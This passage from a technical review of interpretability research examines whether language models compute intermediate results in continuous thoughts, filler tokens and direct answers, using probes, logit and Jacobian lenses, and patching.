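where α, β and γ are fixed weights. L_match is the average absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's hidden states, over all layers, at a single token: the colon in "The answer is:". Only the student's side adjusts to reduce it. The researchers leave the last written step out of the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

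Neither method specifies what any single thought should contain. If intermediate results can be read from the thoughts, the model learned to put them there without being directly trained to.

The table gives the share of GSM8K problems each method gets right. The first two columns are from Shen and colleagues. The third is from *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which retrained all the methods on a larger model with different training data.

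| Training | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.1% | 19.0% | 60.4% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | – | 76.1% |
| CODI | 43.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% |
| Written steps | 44.1% | 61.6% | 88.6% |

The extra positions clearly help, but these figures don't show what the model does with them. Some early evidence suggested that the thoughts hold intermediate results. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), an earlier study applied the logit lens to the thoughts from correctly answered maths problems and found intermediate results among the five highest-scoring tokens.

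### Two steps modulo 50

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task in which every intermediate result is known. Each problem is a list of whole numbers x₁, x₂, … from 1 to 49. The rule is s₁ = x₁ and then

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 50. The second step gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21, which is the answer. The only intermediate result is s₂ = 5, which is not in the question.

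Each step is a multiplication, so a linear probe can't compute s₂ from copies of the inputs, although it could with Yu's additions. Liang and Pan trained their probes only on problems the model had answered correctly, so the model's mistakes could not lower the scores. With 50 possible values, chance accuracy is 2%.

The main model has three layers and six thoughts. On two-step problems, probes read s₂ at all six thoughts with close to 100% accuracy. The logit lens also assigned s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at these thoughts. The last input, x₃, was hardly readable at the thoughts but readable at the answer position with about 85% accuracy. Several attention heads at the answer position attend directly to x₃. The model thus seems to hold s₂ in the thoughts, fetch x₃ separately and combine the two at the end.

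Activation patching supports this division of labour. The researchers doubled one input modulo 50. In the example, this changes 9 to 18, which makes s₂ equal to 9 and the answer 37. They then restored hidden states from the original run, one position at a time. Restoring the hidden state after the second layer at the marker that opens the thoughts brought back the original answer every time. Restoring the first thought worked in about 80% of cases and the second in about 70%, while restoring later thoughts never worked. When they changed x₃ instead, restoring the thoughts had no effect, but restoring the answer position after the second layer always recovered the original answer.

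Liang and Pan ran two further tests. In the first, they paired problems with the same last input but a different s₂, moved a hidden state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to the other problem's answer. In the second, they let the answer position attend to only one of the thought and marker positions at a time. When they blocked all of these positions, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

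| Position | Answer switches after a swap | Accuracy with only this position available |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

A swap at the opening marker changes the answer even though the answer position gets almost nothing directly from that marker, presumably because the thoughts carry the change forward. A probe can read s₂ just as well at the fifth thought, but a swap there does not change the answer. The earlier thoughts still hold the original value, and the answer position can get it from them. The model therefore hardly uses the value at the fifth thought in normal operation.

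The paired problems also differ in their first two inputs, so the swapped state might encode those inputs and not s₂. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by changing the inputs while keeping the result the same, which would have been useful here too. Still, given the probe results, s₂ is almost certainly present at these positions.

It is less clear whether the thoughts compute the intermediate results. A probe can already read s₂ at the opening marker after the second layer, before the model has fed back any thoughts. In two-step problems, then, the ordinary layers compute the intermediate result, and the thoughts store it and pass it on. Liang and Pan's comparison supports this. A three-layer transformer that they trained on answers alone, with no thoughts, also formed the intermediate results in order, each at the next input, but this pattern almost disappeared in a five-layer version.

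Three-step problems give better evidence that the model does part of the computation in its continuous thoughts. On these problems, probes can read s₂ early in the sequence of thoughts, but s₃ only near the end. Patching results are consistent with this. The first two inputs affect the answer through the early thoughts, the third through the closing marker, and the fourth directly at the answer position. Most training runs showed this pattern, but in some, probes could read only s₃.

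### Longer chains

On problems with four or more steps, probes and the logit lens find only the last intermediate result before the answer, or sometimes the last two. With seven steps, for example, s₆ is readable at the early thoughts and s₇ at the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ can't be read at the thoughts or at the input tokens. In Yu's trained Mistral, by contrast, the late results of long problems were missing. The last input still takes its separate route.

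On 31-step problems, the researchers varied the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7, and the same late values appeared each time. Having too few thoughts or layers is therefore not an obvious explanation.

Their explanation is that modulo 50, the model often doesn't need the earlier results. Suppose x₄ = 8 and x₅ = 25. Eight times any number is even, so adding 1 makes s₄ odd. Twenty-five times any odd number leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 50, so adding 1 makes s₅ 26. The model can therefore get s₅ from the last two inputs without knowing s₂, s₃ or the exact value of s₄.

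This happens because 8 and 25 share factors with 50. Multiplying by an input maps d different values onto each possible result, where d is the largest factor the input shares with the modulus, and the distinction between those values is lost. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50. A prime modulus such as 41 shares no factor with any input from 1 to 40, so different values of sₜ₋₁ give different values of sₜ at every step.

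With a modulus of 41, CODI's accuracy was very low, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be read from its continuous thoughts. Signs of step-by-step computation were missing even in two-step problems.

Liang and Pan's theory covers how often a step erases information. It can be extended to how long an earlier value has any influence. That influence ends once the product of the inputs after the value is a multiple of the modulus. The second column of the table gives the average number of steps this takes with random inputs. The other columns give the accuracy Liang and Pan report for three-layer models on problems with up to 32 inputs.

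| Modulus | Steps until an earlier value stops mattering | Answers only | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| 45 | 8 | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| 42 | 9 | 36% | 66% | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 26% | 44% | 100% |
| 44 | 15 | 18% | 34% | 97% |
| 49 | 16 | 9% | 20% | 100% |
| 46 | 45 | 6% | 17% | 94% |
| 41, 43, 47 (primes) | Never | 2–5% | 8–9% | 29–100% |

CODI's accuracy falls in exactly the order of the second column. The modulus 46 behaves almost like a prime, even though about half of the inputs share a factor with it. Nearly all of those inputs erase only whether the earlier value was odd or even. Only the input 23 erases the rest of the information about that value.

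The model trained on answers alone follows the same order with lower accuracy, so the thoughts raise accuracy without removing the underlying difficulty. Models that write their steps mostly avoid this difficulty, although one of them did badly with a modulus of 43. On long chains, CODI seems to learn a method that needs less computation and skips most of the removed steps, as Tsilivis and colleagues saw in some of their models.

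Liang and Pan built a second task from lookup tables to check that erasure matters rather than some other property of primes. Each step applies one of eight fixed tables to the current state, which is one of 50. Some tables keep all 50 states distinct and others merge some of them. On five-step problems, all the intermediate results were readable when every table merged states. Only the late ones were readable when the tables were mixed, and none were reliably readable when every table kept the states distinct. With two to four steps, CODI formed the intermediate results even without merging. So whether step-by-step work breaks down depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the number of steps.

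The researchers also tested which part of the training produces the readable values, using 31-step problems. When they dropped the matching term but still trained the network to write the steps as the teacher, the last intermediate result remained readable. When they also dropped the teacher's task, that result was no longer reliably readable. Training the network to write the steps seems to matter more than matching hidden states directly.

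### The same readings without the feedback loop

Liang and Pan's models are tiny and have learned only one rule. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small trained on word problems and asked whether readable steps are related to feeding hidden states back into the model. They trained Coconut and CODI models along with several controls.

One control keeps Coconut's format and staged schedule but removes the feedback loop. The model receives fixed tokens instead of its own hidden states. These tokens are the same for every problem, and the model learns their vectors in training. Another control keeps the loop but draws 30% of the training steps from other stages of the schedule. The researchers also inserted thought positions into a GPT-2 trained on ordinary written steps and into one pretrained on text but not trained on either task.

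At each thought position, they applied the logit lens to the last layer and checked whether the decoded tokens matched a result from the written solution. They then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Model (GPT-2 Small) | Positions with a readable step result | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy with thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
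| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed thought tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% (writing its steps) | – |
| Untrained | 0.4% | 1.4% | – |

The fixed-token control has the most readable steps, but it is the least accurate of the four models with thoughts and loses little accuracy when the thoughts are removed. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that it reasons most clearly in its thoughts.

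The average is slightly misleading for CODI, because its step results appear only at every other position. The rates are 70–75% at those positions and below 1% in between, while the fixed-token model stays at 59–66% throughout. Coconut and the model trained on written steps also show this alternation, though less regularly, so it can't be specific to CODI's training.

Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the first thought holds the first result, the second thought the second result, and so on. At the first position, the share of matches among the trained GPT-2 models ranged from 18% for Coconut to 64% for CODI. By the fifth, it was below 5% in every model. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. The test is too strict for CODI. A model that puts a result at every other position would have its second result at the third thought, which counts as a miss.

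In a repeat of the work with Llama 3.2 1B, the link between readable steps and reasoning was even weaker. CODI's rate of readable results was 30.2%, about the same as the 30.7% for a Llama with no training on the task. Coconut with mixed stages had the best accuracy of the models with thoughts (51.7%) but by far the lowest rate of readable results (9.0%). It also got 49.4% right without its thoughts, so it evidently relied little on them.

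### What the thoughts contribute

Removing the thoughts gives more direct evidence than reading them. Without them, accuracy on arithmetic falls by 28 percentage points for Coconut and 16 for CODI. CODI's remaining accuracy is slightly above the 19.1% that Shen and colleagues report for a GPT-2 trained on answers alone. Patching results are consistent with this. When Aswal and colleagues ran a model on a different problem and restored all the thoughts from the original run, the output moved most of the way back towards the original in both Coconut and CODI.

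Removing the thoughts is also an imperfect test, because the model was never trained to answer in that format. Part of Coconut's fall to 7.7% may come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of information. The mixed-stage model improves when its thoughts are removed, possibly because it writes out its steps instead, as it did in the early stages that its training kept returning to. Its 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written steps.

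The feedback loop seems to help with arithmetic. Coconut scores 9 points higher than the fixed-token control, which uses the same schedule without the loop. Readable step results don't explain the difference, because the control has more of them.

The results differ on ProsQA, a graph task that Hao and colleagues designed to require planning. Each problem lists statements that link concepts in a network, and the model has to find which target a chain of links leads to. They interrupted Coconut after a few thoughts, made it continue in words and measured the probability of each possible next concept. The probability was spread across several candidates early on and later concentrated on the right ones. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores several paths at once before choosing one.

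Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the fixed-token control, which has no feedback loop, and the reverse pattern in the mixed-stage model, which has one. Removing the thoughts noticeably lowered accuracy only in the mixed-stage model, from 96.0% to 91.8%. Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%, CODI's stayed at 80.0%, and the fixed-token model's went from 95.4% to 95.6%. In these three models, the thoughts barely changed from one position to the next.

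These models can evidently solve the graph problems from the question tokens alone, though the thoughts may still affect the answer when they are present. The researchers changed some answers by amplifying the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and they conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. But they had to amplify by large factors, up to 100, so this is weak evidence about what the thoughts do in normal use.

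The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liang and Pan show that a small CODI model forms an intermediate result and uses it, on a task where a probe could not have computed the result itself. Aswal and colleagues don't dispute that this can happen, but their controls show that a readable result is not evidence of the feedback loop specifically. Liang and Pan's transformer without thoughts shows the same thing. Both studies also find readable values that have little effect on the answer, Liang and Pan at the fifth thought and Aswal and colleagues in the fixed-token model.

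The evidence that CODI uses the result of a particular step is still incomplete for word problems. Aswal and colleagues patched whole thoughts, which may contain numbers from the question as well as results. A stronger test would change only the step's result and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Larger models

Two other causal studies from 2026 go up to models with 8 billion parameters, and both draw stronger conclusions than their numbers support.

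Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found that a linear map can approximately recover the hidden states of written steps from the thoughts. They describe the thoughts as faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning and the early ones as critical. But removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing the whole sequence of thoughts with one from another problem changed 2.5%. Small edits designed to push a thought towards the correct answer changed 21.5–24.1%. So the thoughts can affect the answer, but most answers don't depend on them.

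Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write most of its reasoning and switch to continuous thoughts at points it selects. On problems where the model had used continuous thoughts and answered correctly, replacing the thoughts with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, and leaving them out cut it to 81.0%. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length cut it only to 90.5%.

They conclude that the thoughts carry out computation specific to the problem. But the model still got nine out of ten right with random vectors, which contain no information about the problem, and this suggests otherwise. The zeros may lower accuracy so much because the model never received such an input in training. All these percentages would also fit a sample of just 21 problems, in which case the results for random vectors and no thoughts at all differ by two answers.

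## Intermediate values read inside larger prompted models

Researchers have also found intermediate values in several ordinary models that were prompted to answer immediately. Some of the earlier evidence comes from factual questions, where the intermediate result is a name.

A natural way for a model to complete "The nationality of the performer of the song 'I Feel Love' is" is to identify Donna Summer first. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to the last token of such two-hop questions in LLaMA-2-7B. On average, the unwritten intermediate name peaked in the middle layers and the answer peaked in later ones. The paper rescaled the averaged curves to run from 0 to 1, so they show in which layers the name appears but not how strongly.

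The researchers then edited the hidden state to give the name's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while changing the other tokens' scores as little as possible. This affected the model's prediction of the answer. Some wrong answers were also consistent with a missing intermediate step. When asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, the model named Los Angeles or New York. "United States of America" became readable only at the last layer, too late for the model to look up the capital.

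Recalling a name differs from calculating a number, and a song title may lead a model to recall its performer even when the question doesn't require it. Merin also found that a newer model did not use the unwritten country at the last token. Values that a model must calculate from the prompt are a better comparison with Yu's chains.

### Systems of equations in DeepSeek V3

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is a small system of equations. A problem might define bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, along with variables that don't matter, and ask for 2·cad − 29. The intermediate results are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. In general the chain is

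x → c₁x → y → c₂y → answer,

where c₁ and c₂ are 2 or 3. The prompt contains five solved examples, without steps, and an instruction to reply with just the number.

DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer for 500 of them. At the answer position, the values of the chain appear in order, with the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. At its last token, an ordinary model therefore shows something like the sequence that Yu found only in the trained Mistral.

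The part of the study closest to Yu's experiment is also the least precise. Brauer and colleagues show only colour-coded averages for it, not a recovery rate for each value. An average over 500 problems can look orderly even if few individual problems do.

The researchers then put meaningless tokens, such as dots or a count up from 1, between the question and the answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36% on a slightly easier version of the task. The same intermediate values appeared across the added positions, still in order of depth. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps instead, each value became readable just before the model wrote it.

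Dots can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps as continuous thoughts do, because they are the same in every problem and return no results to the first layer. They presumably help by giving the model more positions to work in at once. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the tasks, which is expected because those tokens can't attend to the question.

To measure how often the values were readable, Brauer and colleagues combined the logit lens readings from all filler positions in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average score across problems, then ranked the number tokens by total score. The table covers 1,824 problems that DeepSeek answered correctly.

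| Value | In the example | Among the top two numbers | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (given in the prompt) | 50 | 2% | 22% |
| c₁x | 100 | 11% | 42% |
| y | 79 | 82% | 95% |
| c₂y | 158 | 61% | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% | 65% |

The exact figure for y is 82.1%. When the researchers scored each problem against the list from a different problem, y was in the top five only 1.3% of the time.

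This is better evidence of computation than a high probe score on Yu's additions, because the logit lens can't have learned to do the arithmetic itself. The filler positions also don't seem to just store copied inputs, because x, the only number in the chain that the model could copy, is the hardest to find.

The low score for c₁x is harder to interpret. Other values may have pushed it down the ranking, which also leaves out the lower half of the layers, where early steps might be more visible. The model may also go from x to y without computing c₁x as a separate number.

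### Moving the values between problems

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on what the filler positions hold. At every layer, the model stores vectors for each token that attention uses when processing later tokens. The researchers took 409 pairs of problems that ended with the same arithmetic but had different values of y, and replaced the stored vectors at 100 filler dots in one problem with those from the other.

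The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. Even so, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates for the next token. So the dots have some influence, but the model usually gave the same answer as before. It could still get the original y from the equations, which the researchers had not changed.

The experiment also doesn't isolate y, because two problems with different values of y must differ in at least one of the numbers that determine y, and the transplanted vectors could encode those numbers.

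In a second, more precise test, DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, with 50 dots before the answer. Using the logit lens, the researchers found the first element's atomic number mainly at 12 of the 53 positions in the filler region. They then replaced vectors in this region with those from a problem with a different first element but the same second one. Replacing all 53 moved the other problem's answer up by 70 places. Replacing just those 12 moved it up by 65, while replacing the remaining 41 moved it by only 12, so the researchers had evidently found the positions that mattered most.

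However, DeepSeek could recall both operands and still fail to add them. When it got an atomic-number sum wrong, both operands were usually still readable, but the sum was among the top two numbers in only 2% of cases, compared with 22% when it answered correctly.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks like these, which they chose because every intermediate result has a name or a number. The logit lens can't detect information that doesn't correspond to tokens in the model's vocabulary, and it is unreliable in early layers. They also describe their comparison between filler and written steps as visual evidence from a single task, which doesn't establish that the model uses two different algorithms.

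### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a middle-layer hidden state as if it were already in the final layer's format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which they used on Anthropic's Claude models.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

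J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where t is a token and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average runs over tokens in 1,000 passages resembling the text used in pretraining. To read a hidden state h_ℓ, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's own output step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

W_U converts a final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The output lists the tokens that the hidden state tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text. Like the logit lens, this method is not trained on a task's intermediate values.

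The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it completed correctly with 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. At the final token, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the last layers. The three numbers appeared in the order of the calculation, although nobody had trained the model to hide its steps.

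They then checked whether the answer depended on these values. To change 21 to another number v, they averaged the hidden states from many prompts in which the first sum was v, subtracted the average from prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single layer. The model switched to the answer implied by v when they did this at about 71% of the depth, but not at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked at about 79% of the depth, and changing 49 worked in the last few layers. These depths roughly match where the lens had found each value.

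Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the steps of a multi-step maths problem appear in the right order. The detailed evidence comes from one worked example with different numbers substituted, which supports the order well for that kind of expression. The paper does not report how often the full sequence appears across a broad set of arithmetic problems.

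### Exchanging one value for another

For a more selective intervention, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two values within a hidden state. The lens assigns a direction to every token. If V holds the directions for "21" and "63", the amounts of each in a hidden state h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The new state is

h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ contains the same two amounts in reverse order. Everything in h outside those two directions stays the same.

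The researchers made such swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same arithmetic problem, at every token and throughout the upper half of the layers.

| Exchange | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top prediction |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top prediction |
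| The 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | More likely, but not the top prediction |
| The 4 or the 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Essentially no effect |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence in this section that a prompted model calculates in steps. Both exchanges insert 63, but the model doubles it and adds 7 in one case, and only adds 7 in the other. If the insertion only pushed the model towards saying "63", the two answers would be the same. If the model had avoided the intermediate sum by working out 2 × 4 + 2 × 17 + 7, replacing 21 with 63 would not have produced 133.

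The last row shows a limit of the method. Sonnet must use the 4 and the 17 to get 21, but changing their lens directions has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens in parts of the hidden state that the lens doesn't cover.

Exchanges also worked on two-hop questions. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, replacing the unwritten concept produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also exchanged the answers directly and compared the two. Exchanging the concept took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

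In another test, they built a linear probe direction for the unwritten concept in each of 90 two-hop prompts by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the concept's lens directions at their original values. A probe could therefore identify a concept mostly from information that has little direct effect on the answer.

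Small numbers were an exception. When a prompt applied a simple operation to a number word, swapping that word's direction never produced the matching answer in 48 trials at normal strength, while swapping countries worked in 42 of 48. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or that the lens has the wrong directions for them. Yu's chains use only numbers from 0 to 19, so failing to find a value in them with this lens would not be good evidence that the value is absent.

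### Removing what the lens finds

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was essentially unaffected, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

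On GSM8K, removing the directions did much more harm when Sonnet answered directly than when it wrote out its steps, as we would expect if writing a result down reduces the need to keep it in the hidden states. But the removal affects whatever is most active at each token, including descriptions of the topic or the task, so it doesn't show which intermediate values a direct answer needs. The swaps of 21 and 42 are better evidence of this.

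### Why Yu's probes found so little

These studies contradict the general claim that prompted models don't go through intermediate steps. They don't contradict what Yu observed in Qwen, because neither study examined that model or chains of only additions and subtractions.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Adding and subtracting | Multiplying by 2 or 3, then adding or subtracting | Adding and multiplying |
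| What the question asks for | A variable with its own equation | A new expression, such as 2·cad − 29 | The expression just given |
| Reading method | Linear probes trained on 1,600 problems | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
| Where the values were read | Answer position | Answer position and filler tokens | Final token |

Compression is unlikely to explain the difference, since both Qwen and DeepSeek ran with 4-bit weights. Brauer and colleagues also repeated the atomic-number analysis on an 8-bit DeepSeek and got similar results. Yu looked only at the last token, but that isn't enough to explain the difference either, because the other studies found intermediate values there too.

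The operations could well explain the conflict, because Yu's chains don't require the intermediate results. DeepSeek could also avoid computing them by simplifying 2·(2·bec − 21) − 29 to 4·bec − 71, but it would first have to multiply and combine the constants, which is probably harder than working through the equations. Repeating Yu's experiment on Qwen with some multiplications in the chain would test this explanation, but none of these studies does so.

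The wording of the question may matter just as much. Yu asks for A, which has its own equation, so Qwen can finish calculating A before it reaches the question and pass only that result to the answer position. DeepSeek can't determine which variable to use, or what to do with it, until it has processed the question. This could explain why y appears at the end of the prompt, but not by itself why x and c₁x also appear there. Asking Qwen for 2A − 3 instead of A would show whether the last token then holds more of the calculation, but this is also untested.

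The reading methods are more similar than they seem. At any one layer, both lenses rank tokens by weighted sums of the hidden state, because the rescaling step doesn't affect the order. If a lens ranks the right number first, a linear probe with the right weights could do the same, so Yu's probes were expressive enough to find such values. But the lenses take their weights from the model, so they could show a faint value that a probe trained on 1,600 problems would miss.

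Applying the logit lens to Qwen on Yu's problems would be a way to check this with little work, but numbers above 9 would be awkward because Qwen, unlike DeepSeek, splits them into separate digits.

The 82.1% for y also makes the contrast with Yu look larger than it is. That figure combines many layers and filler positions, counts second place as a success and leaves out wrong answers, while Yu's probes each read one hidden state and made one guess. In DeepSeek's atomic-number problems without filler, the answer position gave a strong reading for the sum but only weak readings for the two operands, which is similar to what Yu saw in Qwen.

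The models themselves also differ. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, though it uses only about 37 billion for each token, and the Claude models are newer than Qwen2.5. Two-hop facts do not require a large model, since Li and colleagues found the unwritten names in a 7B model. There are some signs that model family matters. Filler tokens did not help Qwen 3 480B, a later and larger Qwen, on addition, although they helped DeepSeek and Kimi. But Brauer and colleagues measured only the Qwen model's accuracy and did not look for intermediate values inside it. None of these studies tests Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude on the same chains with the same method of reading intermediate values, so the effect of the model remains unknown.

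## Minimal pairs and interventions on direct answers

Yu looked for intermediate results only at the last token of the prompt, so Qwen could have held them at earlier tokens. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained a separate probe for every token and layer on similar problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of Yu's 72B model. A typical problem is:

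A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The problems have the form a = k ± b and b = d₁ ± d₂, so b is the only intermediate result. All values are single digits, and the letters, digits and signs vary. The equation for the answer comes first, and Yu's models did worse with this order.

### When the intermediate result becomes readable

In the main experiment, the model wrote out its steps. At the question tokens, before those steps, the best probe identified b in 50.5% of problems and the answer in 17.9%. Inside the written steps, the best probes identified both in at least 97%. Eight other models gave similar results, with scores before the written steps of 29–67% for b and 18–26% for the answer. Five of the nine models had the same score for the answer, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common answer.

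Kudo and colleagues conclude that models have not worked out the answer by the end of the question and compute both values while writing. An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion about b. With the same model and the same kind of problem, its probes identified b before the written steps in 99.7% of cases, which the researchers took to mean that the model had already solved the simple part.

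The difference most likely comes from how the problems were divided between training and testing. Only 110 expressions of the form d₁ ± d₂ give a single-digit result, so each one appears about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. If the hidden state identifies the expression, a probe can memorize each expression's value. The published version excludes every test expression from the training problems. A model that had computed b should represent 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 in much the same way, and a probe trained on one should work on the other. The fall from 99.7% to 50.5% suggests that the earlier probes had largely memorized expressions.

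The preprint also reported an intervention that seemed to confirm the early result. The researchers changed the last digit of b's equation, patched the hidden states at the end of that equation, and found the final answer always changed to match. But the patch covered the token of the changed digit, so it may simply have replaced one input number with another.

Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B answer without intermediate steps, and it got 77.8% of the problems right. The best probes on the question's tokens identified b in 69.1% of problems and the answer in 40.8%. For probes from the start of the reply onwards, these figures were 79.2% and 80.7%. None reached the 90% that Kudo and colleagues required to count a value as computed. They suggest that when the model can't solve a problem, its hidden states probably don't contain the values either.

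That threshold was hard to reach in this condition because the probes learn to predict the correct answer, and the model was about to write a wrong one in more than a fifth of the problems. The overall scores also don't show how the probes did on those problems, so Merin repeated the experiment and scored them separately. The probe identified b slightly more often when the model's answer was wrong (77%) than when it was right (73%), but most of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where b was easiest to read. Among problems with the same signs, the probe did about 4 points worse when the answer was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

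### A digit that is present but hard to read

Merin's objection to Yu's use of failed probes also applies to Kudo and colleagues. Merin also criticizes both studies for treating a successful probe as evidence that a model computed a value. To test this reasoning, Merin used a digit printed in the question, a value that needs no computation.

Merin took a number in a GSM8K word problem and made ten copies of the problem that differed only in that number's last digit. Any two copies form a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ in a single token. If their hidden states differ at the last token of the prompt, the changed digit must be the cause.

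Suppose the hidden state at that token is roughly

h = c + v_d,

where c depends on the rest of the question and v_d on the digit d. The average over the ten copies is c + v̄, where v̄ is the average of the ten digit vectors. Subtracting it leaves v_d − v̄, which no longer depends on the question. Merin trained a linear probe on these differences and tested it on questions it had not seen. An ordinary probe, by contrast, gets one prompt at a time and has to pick out v_d while c varies from question to question.

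The table compares the two kinds of probe in two standard Qwen models and two Ouro models. Ouro is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times. Random guessing scores 10%.

| Probe and training data | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs, 77 questions | 92–97% | 79% on average | 88% on average | 85% on average |
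| Ordinary probe, 77 questions | 15–23% | 14–17% | 12–14% | 13–27% |
| Ordinary probe, 5,249 questions | 36% | 22% | 19% | 43% |
| Ordinary probe, 45,249 questions | – | 31% | – | 52% |

The digit is clearly present in all four models, but an ordinary probe usually fails to detect it, even with far more training data than Yu's 1,600 problems. The digit changes the hidden state only a little, and the rest of the question causes much larger changes along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten copies of a question varied only 5–7% as much as different questions did.

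The minimal-pair probe has an advantage because it uses the other copies of the test question, so it can't decode a new prompt without such copies. Its success shows that the digit leaves a consistent trace, so an ordinary probe's failure is only weak evidence that the digit is absent.

The same experiment weakens the evidence from successful probes. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the questions, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches." In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe identified the last digit of this number with at least 96% accuracy and a colour word in the same sentence with at least 99%. Changing the irrelevant number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer. Input tokens evidently leave traces at the end of the prompt even when they are irrelevant to the problem, so a probe may derive a computed value from these traces.

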